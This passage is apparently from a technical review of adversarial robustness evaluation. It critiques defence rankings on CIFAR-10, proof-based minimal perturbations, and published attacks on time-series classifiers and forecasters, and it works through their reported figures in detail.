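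One ℓ2 reversal is harder to dismiss. At the standard budget of 0.5, an ℓ∞-trained network by Wang and colleagues has 71.1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, while the MSD network, trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, has 58.9 per cent. At larger budgets the MSD network becomes the more accurate of the two, as model A overtakes model B in the five-input example.

To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues define a defence optimality index. For each image, they take the smallest perturbation found for each network and keep the largest of these. The resulting values give the curve of an imaginary best defence. The index is the area under a network's own curve divided by the area under this best curve. For models A and B, the imaginary defence has perturbation sizes of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 10 and an area of 4.6, so A scores 87 per cent and B 65 per cent.

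The area is measured up to the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, where every other curve has also reached zero. Each network's area therefore equals its mean smallest perturbation, and the index ranks defences by that mean. A few images that need very large perturbations can decide the order, even at budgets too large to matter in practice. Under ℓ2, the MSD network scores 60.4 per cent and Wang's network 59.5, although the two differ by 12 points at the standard budget.

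The index shows how much robustness depends on the norm. Each of the first four networks in the table has the highest CIFAR-10 score in the norm it was trained for. The last network in the table is the MSD network. All figures are percentages from the 12,000-query ensembles.

| Network trained on | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 attacks (sTRADES) | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |
| ℓ1 attacks | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
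| ℓ2 attacks | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |

The network most robust to sparse attacks ranks 18th of 20 in each of the other norms. The network trained on ℓ1 attacks does well in every norm except ℓ∞, where it ranks 16th.

### Why a pool of attacks cannot certify the worst case

An optimality of 100 per cent means only that no attack in the pool did better. If the true smallest perturbations were half the size of the best ones found, the best attack would still score 100 per cent. Pintor and colleagues note that most attacks are variations on one technique and tend to fail together, so adding more attacks may not reveal the error. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient attacks, and they acknowledge that their pool cannot fairly evaluate defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack, by contrast,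 includes a random search, which does not use gradients.

The same limit applies to a shortcut they propose for developers. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, they would reject the new defence, since more queries can only lower its curve. This is sound for comparing the two under the same ensemble, but the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the new defence's curve.

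Unlike an attack, a proof gives a lower bound on the perturbation size needed to change a prediction. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex, a program that treats a ReLU network as a system of linear equations with on–off conditions. Given a distance, Reluplex either proves that no adversarial example exists within that distance or returns one. The researchers started from a perturbation found by Carlini and Wagner's method and repeatedly halved the range between the proven lower bound and the smallest known adversarial perturbation until it was narrower than 0.001. The proof does not use gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it.

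The MNIST network had three layers of 24 neurons and an accuracy of 97 per cent. Each row covers 90 searches, one for each pairing of ten images with the nine other digits they could be turned into. The perturbation sizes are averages over the searches that finished.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Size found by the attack | Proven smallest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
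| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

Under ℓ∞, the attack was about 12 per cent from the optimum on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the perturbation it found. Gradient descent had moved towards the wrong local minimum, and random restarts did not help much. A small initial step towards the proven solution corrected this, but an attacker would not know that direction. The finished searches may be the easier ones, since the attack's average ℓ∞ size on the ordinary network was 0.042 for these and 0.063 for all 90.

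The proofs also showed that adversarial training had worked on this network. In the 35 cases where the ℓ∞ search finished both with and without adversarial training, the training raised the average proven minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these minimums are proven, no future attack can overturn the result for those images and target digits.

Robustness proofs that cover only part of a test set still bound the robust accuracy. If 40 per cent of inputs are proved robust at some perturbation budget, and an attack leaves 55 per cent correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is between 40 and 55 per cent. The undecided inputs are the 15 per cent that the attack failed to change but that were not proved robust.

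In 2017, exact proofs were practical only for networks with a few hundred neurons, far smaller than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest applying a new defence to a small network first. They expect a defence that fails on a large dataset to fail on a small one too, where a proof can expose the failure. Success on the small network does not guarantee that the defence will work at larger scale.

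## Archive-wide experiments with dense attacks on time series

Sign-step attacks need almost no changes for time series, except that the attacker has no pixel range to stay within and usually measures ε in standard deviations. Time-series classifiers differ more from their image counterparts. Convolutional networks slide one-dimensional filters along the series, while recurrent networks process it one time step at a time, passing a hidden state from each step to the next.

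Image researchers mostly compare many networks on two or three datasets, while time-series researchers tend to train one or two architectures from scratch on each of dozens of small datasets. The time-series experiments therefore give more information about how the data affect vulnerability and less about defences.

### A ResNet on 85 datasets

In 2019, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues knew of only one earlier attack on time-series classifiers, which covered a single simulated dataset. They trained a separate ResNet with nine convolutional layers on each of the 85 datasets then in the UCR archive. They reported that attacking the test series at ε = 0.1 reduced accuracy by an average of 43.2 per cent with FGSM and 56.89 per cent with the basic iterative method.

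Those figures are percentage points, not percentages of the original accuracy. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published accuracies for each dataset, which average 83.2 per cent before the attacks, 40.0 per cent after FGSM and 27.3 per cent after the iterative method. The drops are therefore 43.3 and 55.9 points, so 56.89 is probably a misprint for 55.89. As percentages of the original accuracy, the drops are 52 and 67 per cent.

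Accuracy was lower under the iterative method than under FGSM on 77 of the 85 datasets, equal on four and higher on four. The difference was very large on wafer, a set of sensor readings from chip manufacturing, where accuracy fell from 99.8 per cent to 86.6 under FGSM and to 7.3 under the iterative method. On FordA, which contains recordings of engine noise, larger budgets let the iterative method reduce accuracy almost to zero but did not help FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues had also found that larger budgets did not help FGSM on ImageNet.

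Ismail Fawaz and colleagues chose several datasets to illustrate possible frauds. On Coffee, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 50 under FGSM and 35.7 under the iterative method. On Beef, where an attacker might want to pass off adulterated meat as pure, it fell from 76.7 per cent to 20 and 10. On SmallKitchenAppliances, where the network uses a day's electricity readings to tell kettles, microwaves and toasters apart, it fell from 78.9 per cent to 40.5 and 21.9. These attacks were untargeted, so the Coffee result includes errors that would not help a dishonest dealer. The Coffee test set also has only 28 samples, of which the network classified 10 correctly under the iterative attack.

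### Why a small drop can mean a successful attack

Because these attacks were computed without the true labels, they sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. On DiatomSizeReduction, accuracy rose from 30.1 per cent to 46.7 per cent under FGSM and to 34.6 per cent under the iterative method.

The effect is easiest to see with two classes. If an attack changes every prediction, every right answer becomes wrong and every wrong answer becomes right, so the accuracies before and after add up to 100 per cent. They do so for the iterative method on several two-class datasets:

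| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Yoga | 87.2 | 12.8 |
| Ham | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| Herring | 64.1 | 35.9 |
| Wine | 61.1 | 38.9 |

Wine's drop of 22 points is one of the smallest in the archive, yet the attack probably changed the prediction for every sample. Ranking datasets by their drop in accuracy therefore makes those on which the network was already poor look hard to attack. The average accuracy of 27.3 per cent after the attack also overstates robust accuracy, because it includes inputs that the network got right only after the attack.

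### Are short series harder to attack?

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues observed that networks trained on short series were harder to fool. They thought this unsurprising, since an attacker with fewer points to change can add less perturbation in total. ItalyPowerDemand, whose 24-point series are the shortest in the archive, had the second-smallest drop under both attacks if we leave out DiatomSizeReduction. In the example they plotted, FGSM needed an ε of at least 0.3 to fool the network.

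The √d law from the first-order theory leads to the same expectation. A sign step of 0.3 on a series of 24 points should shift a neuron's output by about 0.3√24, or 1.5, the same as a step of 0.1 on 216 points. The next three shortest datasets, whose series have 60 to 70 points, also fit the pattern, since their accuracy fell by only 6 to 15 percentage points under the iterative method.

Slightly longer series do not fit this pattern. On the archive's ten datasets of 80-point finger-bone outlines, average accuracy fell from 79.1 to 14.4 per cent, a larger drop than the average for the whole archive. The table shows that length is also a poor predictor of the drop on other datasets.

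| Dataset | Points | Before | After FGSM | After iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 91.6 |
| Synthetic control | 60 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| TwoLeadECG | 82 | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Two Patterns | 128 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| SwedishLeaf | 128 | 95.4 | 31.2 | 16.0 |
| GunPoint | 150 | 99.3 | 31.3 | 6.7 |
| FordA | 500 | 91.8 | 33.9 | 21.6 |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | 720 | 78.9 | 40.5 | 21.9 |
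| CinCECGTorso | 1,639 | 83.8 | 25.4 | 23.3 |

The series in Two Patterns and SwedishLeaf have the same length, but the accuracy drops on the two datasets differ by 76 points. Accuracy fell further on GunPoint than on CinCECGTorso, whose series are more than ten times as long.

The design of the network may explain why length matters so little. This ResNet has residual connections and an averaging layer, which the √d proof does not cover. Each of its three blocks has filters spanning 8, 5 and 3 time steps, so each output of the last convolutional layer depends on at most 1 + 3 × (7 + 4 + 2) = 40 time steps. The network then averages these local outputs over the whole series. If a sign step shifts every local output by 0.5, the average also shifts by 0.5, whether the series has 100 points or 1,000. To first order, length should therefore matter mainly below about 40 points, and ItalyPowerDemand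 is the only dataset that short.

The remaining possible explanation is that the data differ. Again excluding DiatomSizeReduction, three of the archive's six simulated datasets (CBF, Two Patterns and synthetic control) were among the six hardest to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggested that, because people designed these classes around their own intuition, a change too small to notice might not alter the network's decision. But the network's accuracy on the other three simulated datasets fell to between 4.6 and 36.1 per cent.

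Noise is another possible explanation. Each CBF series is a simple shape with random noise added. Even after z-normalisation, this noise is about three times as large as the attack budget, so the network has to learn to ignore it. But noise cannot fully explain the result either, because the series in ShapeletSim are mostly noise and accuracy there still fell from 100 to 36.1 per cent.

A cleaner test of length would resample the same series to several lengths and train a network on each, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did with images. Comparing different datasets cannot separate the effect of length from their other differences.

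### Attacks that carry over to another classifier

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also tested the series they had perturbed for the ResNet on a fully convolutional network (FCN). The FCN's average accuracy fell by 38.2 points on the FGSM series and 42.8 points on the iterative ones. These drops were 88 and 77 per cent as large, respectively, as those on the ResNet. Extra iterations fit a perturbation more closely to one network, so some of their added effect is lost on another.

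On the wafer dataset, the iterative attack fooled the FCN less often than FGSM did, although it had almost completely fooled the ResNet. The FCN classified 81.2 per cent of the iterative series correctly, compared with 64.3 per cent of the FGSM series. The two networks are similar, with the same filter lengths and averaging layer, so attacks may transfer less well to a network whose design differs more.

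In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019), Karim, Majumdar and Darabi attacked a classifier that has no gradient. It compares a new series with every training series using dynamic time warping (DTW), a similarity measure that allows for differences in timing, and copies the label of the most similar one. They trained a small "student" network to imitate the classifier's answers, attacked the student, and tested the altered series on the original classifier.

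Karim and colleagues' attack is a neural network that takes a series and the gradient for that series, and outputs an altered version in a single forward pass. Training minimises a weighted sum of the distance from the original series and a measure of how far the classifier is from choosing a target class. Karim and colleagues tried five weightings of the two terms on 42 UCR datasets of sensor and medical signals.

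The attacks produced adversarial examples for both the FCN and the DTW classifier on all 42 datasets, although some results depended on the settings. On the Trace dataset, three of the four kinds of attack produced none when the target was class 1. When the target was class 2, the white-box attack on the FCN produced 37 and the other three produced between 1 and 9.

The white-box attack on the FCN found significantly more adversarial examples than any attack on the DTW classifier. This does not show that the DTW classifier is more robust, because a poor imitation of that classifier would also make the attack fail. Access to the DTW classifier's scores, rather than only its labels, made no significant difference (p = 0.19). Karim and colleagues contradict themselves on whether black-box attacks found more adversarial examples for the FCN or for the DTW classifier.

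Their success counts are also not comparable with those of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, because the weights do not limit the size of the perturbation. A sign step of 0.1 has a mean squared change of 0.01. In the black-box attack on the FCN, the mean squared change was 0.049 for CinCECGTorso and 0.269 for ChlorineConcentration. The ChlorineConcentration perturbation has more than a quarter of the energy of a z-normalised signal, which gives a signal-to-distortion ratio of under 6 dB, compared with 20 dB for the sign step.

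### Do recurrent networks block gradient attacks?

A recurrent network computes each hidden state, hₜ, from the previous state and the current value, and classifies the series from the final state. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) claim in *TSFool* that this loop "prevents direct model differentiation" and that gradient attacks therefore work poorly on recurrent classifiers.

The claim is too strong, because a loop that runs 150 times is the same calculation as 150 layers with shared weights, and the chain rule applies to it as to any other network. Developers already train recurrent networks by treating the loop as a stack of layers, a method called unrolling. Wang and colleagues accept that unrolling is possible but object that it is slow and scales badly to long series. An attacker needs one pass through the unrolled network per step, much as the developer did in training.

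Recurrence creates a difficulty because the gradient for an early time step is a product of many factors. If each factor is 0.9, the gradient for the first of 150 points is only 0.00000015 times what it would be without recurrence. An attack that follows the gradient's direction under an ℓ2 budget would put almost all its change near the end of the series. A sign step is less affected because it changes every point by the same amount, as long as the computer still gets the gradient's sign right. But the early points have little influence on such a network's output, so changing them helps the attacker little.

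Wang and colleagues propose TSFool, an attack that uses no gradients. It looks for a series that the network misclassifies even though the series lies well inside its true class. It then takes the nearest correctly classified series of that class and moves it towards the misclassified one, stopping just before the prediction changes. Finally, it adds a little random noise to push the series across the decision boundary.

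To measure how well the result blends in, Wang and colleagues define a camouflage coefficient:

C is the scaled distance to the true class's centre divided by the scaled distance to the wrong class's centre, where each distance is scaled by dividing it by that class's average distance.

If the series in each class are an average distance of 4 from their class centre, and the altered series is 2 from the centre of its true class and 6 from that of the wrong one, then C = (2/4)/(6/4) = 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. A value above 1 means that the altered series resembles the wrong class more than the true one, so it is no longer surprising that the network assigns it to the wrong class.

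Wang and colleagues report that TSFool beat six white-box and three black-box attacks on 11 datasets, including some with several channels. This result does not prove that recurrence weakened the gradient attacks. TSFool chooses which series to attack, while they say existing methods perturb all the test data, so the comparison is fair only if every method is tested on the same series. Their formula for PGD also sets the step size equal to the entire perturbation budget. If the experiments used that setting, PGD could only jump between extremes and would have been weaker than usual.

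A more direct test is to run the same gradient attacks on recurrent and non-recurrent networks trained on the same data. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) did this in *GENADA*, a preprint that also proposes its own attack. Like the attack of Karim and colleagues, GENADA trains a network to generate perturbations. The iterative version, iGENADA, applies this network several times. The targets were an LSTM (a common recurrent network), ResCNN (a convolutional network) and PatchTST (a transformer). All three datasets have two classes, with series of 144 to 235 points. The table gives the percentage of predictions that each attack changed.

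| Dataset | Network | FGSM | Iterative, 10 steps | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
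| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |

The iterative attack was weakest against the LSTM on every dataset, which gives Wang and colleagues some support. But it still changed more than 80 per cent of the LSTM's predictions on GunPoint and Strawberry. Only the PowerCons result looks like a failure of the gradient, and the attack itself probably caused it. On that dataset, ten steps did worse than one, while iGENADA changed 67.4 per cent of the predictions, so adversarial examples existed for most of the series.

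iGENADA's result is also evidence against the idea that an LSTM cannot be differentiated. Baronov and colleagues trained their generators by backpropagating the loss through the target network. The gradients were therefore available, and good enough to train a successful attack. The iterative attack may have stalled because the LSTM was so confident that the cross-entropy gradient became tiny, as happened with some image defences. Running it again with the margin as the loss, or from several random starts, would test this.

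FGSM can perform poorly even on a convolutional network, which has no recurrence. On GunPoint, it changed 6.4 per cent of ResCNN's predictions, while the iterative attack changed 98.9 per cent. FGSM had been far more successful on GunPoint in Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' experiments, with about a third of the perturbation budget, which suggests that the single step overshot on ResCNN.

Baronov and colleagues give the budget only as a range, 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data, so the attacks in one row may not have used exactly the same ε. The figures for GENADA and iGENADA are the best over several generator designs, which favours them. The budgets are also three to four times the 0.1 used in the 2019 study, which makes the high success rates less surprising.

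PatchTST was somewhat harder to fool than ResCNN with the iterative attack, but the attack still changed 67 to 97 per cent of its predictions. These results come from three small datasets, and Baronov and colleagues trained each target network on the dataset in question, so the results do not show how a large model pretrained on many other series would respond.

### Budgets that allow for timing

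All of these experiments compare the altered series with the original at each time step. For many signals, this is a poor measure of similarity. If a heartbeat is shifted one reading later, a doctor may see the same heartbeat, but the original and delayed series can differ greatly at each step. An ℓp budget small enough to exclude visible noise will usually exclude the delay too.

DTW removes this penalty by letting one time step match a neighbouring one. An alignment is a list of matched pairs that starts with the first point of both series and ends with the last point of both. Each new pair moves one step forward in one series or in both. The DTW distance is the square root of the smallest sum of squared differences between matched points over all alignments.

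Take the series (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) and a delayed copy, (0, 0, 0, 3, 0). Matching equal positions gives a squared difference of 9 at the third point and another 9 at the fourth, so the ℓ2 distance is √18, or 4.24. DTW can use this alignment instead:

| Point in the original | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in the delayed copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Values | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

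The second point of the original matches two points in the copy, which compensates for the delay and lines up both peaks, so the DTW distance is 0.

Taha Belkhouja and Janardhan Doppa proposed some attacks that use DTW instead of an ℓp norm, and others that limit how much summary statistics such as the mean and standard deviation can change. The next table compares the delayed copy with a jagged copy, (0.5, −0.5, 3.5, −0.5, 0.5), in which every value has changed by 0.5.

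| Change from (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) | Delayed copy | Jagged copy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 4.24 | 1.12 |
| DTW distance | 0 | 1.12 |
| Change in mean | 0 | 0.10 |
| Change in standard deviation | 0 | 0.27 |

The delayed copy's ℓ2 distance from the original is almost four times that of the jagged copy. The delay does not affect the other three measures.

The DTW distance between two series of equal length is never greater than their ℓ2 distance, because matching equal positions is one of the alignments DTW can choose. A DTW budget of ε therefore permits every perturbation that an ℓ2 budget of ε permits, and others. A good attack should succeed more often under the DTW budget, even if the classifier is not especially vulnerable to changes in timing.

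DTW is also harder to optimise. For two series of T points, the standard method fills in a table of T² squared differences, which means 22,500 entries for GunPoint and about 2.7 million for CinCECGTorso. The best alignment can also switch abruptly as the series changes, so the distance is not differentiable everywhere. An attacker can avoid both problems by fixing an alignment in advance. The total for that alignment is a smooth sum of squares with a simple gradient. It is never smaller than the minimum over all alignments, so any perturbation that meets the budget under the fixed alignment also meets the DTW budget.

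Two time series can have a DTW distance of 0 and still differ in meaning. Some heart conditions show up in the intervals between beats, and unconstrained DTW can stretch or shrink those intervals without increasing the distance. An evaluator can cap how many steps apart two matched points may lie, but the right cap depends on the signal. A shift of one step may be trivial in a recording with hundreds of readings per second but important in one with hourly readings.

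Summary statistics can similarly miss large changes to a series. Randomly shuffling the time steps leaves the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum unchanged, although the result may look nothing like the original. A limit on these statistics therefore needs a second limit that preserves the order of events, such as a cap on the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation or on the change in the differences between neighbouring points.

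## Experiments that attack selected parts of a time series

A dense attack changes nearly every point of a series, but many of these changes may be unnecessary. Several research groups have therefore tried to fool networks by changing only part of the series. Few of them kept the perturbation size equal when comparing their attacks with dense ones.

### Steps, intervals and channels

A sparse attack on a series can change scattered time steps, one continuous interval, or a few whole channels. Suppose a recording has 10 channels and 100 time steps, and the attacker may change 100 of its 1,000 values. The attacker could change one entire channel, 10 time steps in every channel, or any other 100 values.

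Requiring the changed points to follow a fixed pattern can weaken an attack but never strengthen it. Suppose the gradient of the margin with respect to a six-point series is (4, 0, 0, 3, 2, 2), and the attacker may change two points by 0.1 each. To first order, the attacker can lower the margin by up to 0.7 if the two points can be anywhere, but by at most 0.5 if they must be neighbours.

### Why a count of time steps needs a height limit

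In a linear model with no limit on the size of each change, changing one time step is always enough to change the predicted class, so the smallest ℓ0 size is 1 for every series, however robust the classifier. If the margin is 1 and one gradient entry is 0.05, moving that point by just over 20 standard deviations makes the margin negative. A point with an entry of 0.001 would have to move by more than 1,000 standard deviations.

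The same problem arises with a ReLU network, even though it is only piecewise linear. Once one point has moved far enough, the neurons stop switching on and off, and the margin changes at a constant rate. If the margin is falling then, a large enough spike will make the network misclassify the series.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, ran SparseFool, the sparse image attack, on a series of 128 points. The attack fooled a convolutional network by changing only four points, but it did not limit the size of the changes, and they were large enough to disturb the series' overall trend.

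### Choosing intervals by gradient

In their own attack, TIA, Kim and colleagues limit each change to 0.1. The attack repeats these operations for 20 steps:

- Compute the gradient and add up its entries in every window of five neighbouring points.
- Select the points around each window whose total reaches a threshold.
- Take a sign step at the selected points and restore all the others to their original values.
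- If the attack has not succeeded after half the steps, lower the threshold steadily so that more points qualify.

Once the network misclassifies the series, the attack penalizes large changes where the series is nearly flat. In a stretch that varies a tenth as much as the most variable one, for example, the penalty applies to changes above 0.01.

The published selection formula can misrank windows because it sums gradient entries with their signs. A window with entries (3, −3, 3, −3, 3) sums to 3 and ranks below a window of five 1s, although a sign step on the first window would raise the loss three times as much. A window of five −3s would rank below both. Summing absolute values would solve both problems.

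Kim and colleagues tested TIA on fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on 55 UCR datasets. It succeeded about as often as the basic iterative method, which changed more than 80 per cent of the points in most examples. On the 128-point series, TIA needed to change only five points. Changing five points by 0.1 each gives an ℓ2 size of 0.22, compared with 1.13 for changing all 128 by the same amount.

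Both attacks had the same ℓ∞ budget, so the iterative method could in principle have found any perturbation that TIA found. The result therefore shows that many of the dense attack's changes were redundant, but not that the dense attack would fail if limited to TIA's ℓ2 size, which would allow it to change each point in this series by only 0.02.

As a control, Kim and colleagues kept only randomly chosen parts of the iterative method's finished perturbation, changing as many points on average as TIA did. This fooled the networks less often than TIA on every dataset. But the control did not re-optimise the remaining changes, whereas TIA recomputed its perturbation at every step. Shirian and colleagues found that trimming a finished image perturbation can reduce an attack's success by half or more, so part of TIA's advantage may not come from where it placed the changes. A fairer control would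 choose random intervals first and then run the full attack inside them.

### Shapelets and SFAttack

Gu, Zhong and colleagues propose SFAttack in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*. SFAttack chooses the interval to perturb before computing any gradient. It looks for a shapelet, the segment that best separates the classes. To score a candidate segment, it measures the segment's distance from the best-matching part of each training series, then uses these distances to split the training series into near and far groups.

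The score is the information gain, which is how much the split reduces uncertainty about the class. Suppose two classes have five series each, and the split puts four series from one class and one from the other in each group. The entropy then falls from 0.69 to 0.50, a gain of 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a perfect split.

The attack then takes ten steps, each of which works as follows:

- Compute the gradient of a loss that favours one wrong class, that of the most similar series with a different label.
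- Scale the part of the gradient inside the shapelet's interval to an ℓ2 length of 1, and the part outside to 0.1.
- Convert the result to frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, remove the lowest quarter, convert it back and restore its original ℓ2 size.
- Add a small multiple of the result to the series.

This concentrates the change without making it sparse. Before filtering, about 99 per cent of each step's energy lies inside the interval, but the interval covers half the series. The other half changes too, so the ℓ0 size is usually the full length of the series.

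Filtering can also spread the change beyond the selected interval. For a series of four points, removing the lowest quarter of the frequencies means subtracting the mean. A change of (1, 1, 0, 0), confined to the first two points, then becomes (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), with as much energy outside the interval as inside. A change whose mean is already zero, such as (1, −1, 0, 0), is unaffected.

The filter also weakens the theoretical case for the attack. To first order, a step along the gradient raises the loss at least as much as a sign step of equal ℓ2 size, but a filtered step no longer follows the gradient. If the gradient in the example is (1, 1, 0, 0), an unfiltered step of ℓ2 size 1.41 raises the loss by 2, while a filtered step of the same size raises it by 1.41, no more than a sign step would.

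Gu and colleagues also argue that the shapelet is the better target whatever the lengths of the segments. But to first order, the better target is the segment whose gradient has the larger ℓ2 norm, and that norm depends partly on length. If the gradient is (2, 1) inside a two-point shapelet and 1 at each of six points outside it, the norms are 2.24 and 2.45. The rest of the series is then the better target, even though none of its gradient entries is larger than those in the shapelet. SFAttack also uses one interval for every series in a class, so it can miss a pattern that comes earlier or later in some recordings.

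### What SFAttack's 17 per cent means

Gu and colleagues tested SFAttack and six other attacks on heartbeats, gestures and speech sounds, with three classifiers for each dataset. SFAttack had the highest success rate in six of the nine combinations and the smallest reported ℓ2 size in all nine. The table compares SFAttack with PGD on one classifier, the convolutional network InceptionTime.

| Data | PGD, success | PGD, ℓ2 size | SFAttack, success | SFAttack, ℓ2 size |
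|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 84.1% | 14.8 | 82.6% | 13.3 |
| Gestures | 76.2% | 17.8 | 75.4% | 13.6 |
| Speech sounds | 87.1% | 5.7 | 89.5% | 4.7 |

Gu and colleagues report that SFAttack reduces ℓ2 size by about 17.4 per cent at comparable success. We get almost the same figure from their tables by comparing the sum of SFAttack's nine sizes with the sum of the smallest rival sizes in each case.

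However, the reported sizes do not fit the stated budget. Every attack had an ε of 0.25, and SFAttack's ten steps should add up to an ℓ2 size of at most about 0.25, but its reported sizes range from 4.6 to 15.3. FGSM's sign step has a fixed height, so its ℓ2 size should be the same for every network, but on the heartbeat data it is 15.8 for one network and 17.9 for another. Perhaps the table uses a different scale or adds up several series. Without an explanation, the 17 per cent is weak evidence about perturbation size.

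Gu and colleagues do not explain how the white-box attacks obtained a useful gradient for a third classifier, MiniRocket. Its features are the proportions of filter outputs that are positive, and a tiny change to the series usually leaves these proportions unchanged, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The evidence for choosing a shapelet is also weak. On the heartbeat data with InceptionTime, using a randomly placed segment of the same length lowered the success rate only from 82.6 to 81.9 per cent, while the reported ℓ2 size rose from 13.3 to 15.3. However, each segment covers half the series, so the random one would share, on average, between half and three quarters of its points with the shapelet. A much shorter segment would give a clearer test.

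### A penalty on the number of changes

Instead of selecting an interval, an attacker can add a penalty for each change and let the optimiser decide where to make them. Liu, Li and Chen (2024), in *Evaluating Model Robustness Using Adaptive Sparse L0 Regularization*, do this in an attack called ASLO. It adds a small multiple of

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ²)

to the loss. This is the smooth count from σ-zero, except that σ-zero has σ in the denominator where ASLO has σ². σ-zero's setting of 0.001 therefore corresponds to about 0.032 in ASLO.

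The two attacks differ more in how they use the count. σ-zero keeps σ fixed and resets small changes to zero after each step. ASLO never resets them, and it lowers σ when the attack is improving and raises it otherwise. A change of 0.01 counts as 0.01 when σ is 0.1, as 0.5 when σ is 0.01, and as 0.99 when σ is 0.001.

Because ASLO's changes rarely reach exactly zero, Liu, Li and Chen treat any change below 0.000001 as zero. On a z-normalised series, this threshold is a millionth of a standard deviation, so changes below it rarely affect the classification. But if the perturbation barely crosses the decision boundary, removing them could restore the correct classification. A true ℓ0 count would require resetting these points to their original values and running the network again to check that the attack still succeeds.

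Liu, Li and Chen tested ASLO on the 128 UCR datasets with four networks. The table gives averages for ASLO and for the same attack with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty. The ℓ2 sizes include only successful attacks.

| Network | Success, no penalty | Success, ℓ1 | Success, ASLO | ℓ2 size, ℓ1 | ℓ2 size, ASLO | Unchanged points, ℓ1 | Unchanged points, ASLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 60% | 60% | 59% | 0.65 | 0.57 | 10.6 | 14.5 |
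| ResNet-18 | 91% | 90% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 37.2 | 27.2 |
| MACNN | 58% | 38% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 241.6 | 220.7 |
| LSTM-FCN | 73% | 73% | 68% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 45.7 | 32.5 |

The ℓ1 penalty left more points unchanged on three of the four networks, so the smooth count did not generally make the attack sparser. Many UCR series have several hundred points, so if the counts are averages per series, ASLO changed most points on every network except perhaps MACNN.

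The two penalties also differed in strength. Liu, Li and Chen multiplied both by 0.00001, but for a perturbation with 100 changes of 0.1 each, the smooth count is close to 100 when σ is small, while the ℓ1 size is 10. ASLO's penalty for such a perturbation was therefore about ten times the ℓ1 penalty.

On MACNN, both penalties seem to have stopped the attack too early. In failed attacks, the perturbation's average ℓ2 size was 0.38 without a penalty, 0.11 with ASLO and 0.03 with ℓ1. If the objective gives too little weight to misclassification, the search can settle on a small perturbation before it reaches the decision boundary, as can happen when Carlini and Wagner's trade-off constant is too low.

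This also makes the average size of the successful perturbations misleading. With ASLO, that average fell from 0.45 to 0.16 on MACNN, but the success rate also fell, from 58 to 40 per cent. If the lost successes had an average size of about 1.1, losing them would explain the whole drop in the average. On Inception and ResNet-18, the success rate hardly changed, so ASLO probably did find somewhat smaller perturbations there.

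### Sparse attacks on forecasters

A forecaster predicts a series' future values, so an attack on it aims to increase the forecast error. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, attacked a model that forecasts ten related series together. Their attack makes the forecast of one series worse by changing only the histories of κ other series.

The attack runs PGD on all the permitted series. It then adds up the absolute changes in each one, keeps the changes to the κ series with the largest totals and undoes the rest. This step resembles the projection in PGD₀, but it happens only once, after the search. Liu, Park and colleagues also tried a probabilistic attack that learns which series to change and by how much.

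The table shows the weighted quantile loss, which measures the error of the whole predicted distribution and is higher for worse forecasts. The Traffic experiment had two target series, so the attacker could change at most eight others.

| Series the attacker may change | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, PGD then pruning | 0.285 | 0.341 | 0.456 | 0.577 | 0.669 | 0.828 |
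| Electricity, probabilistic | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.725 | 0.914 | 0.999 | 1.032 |
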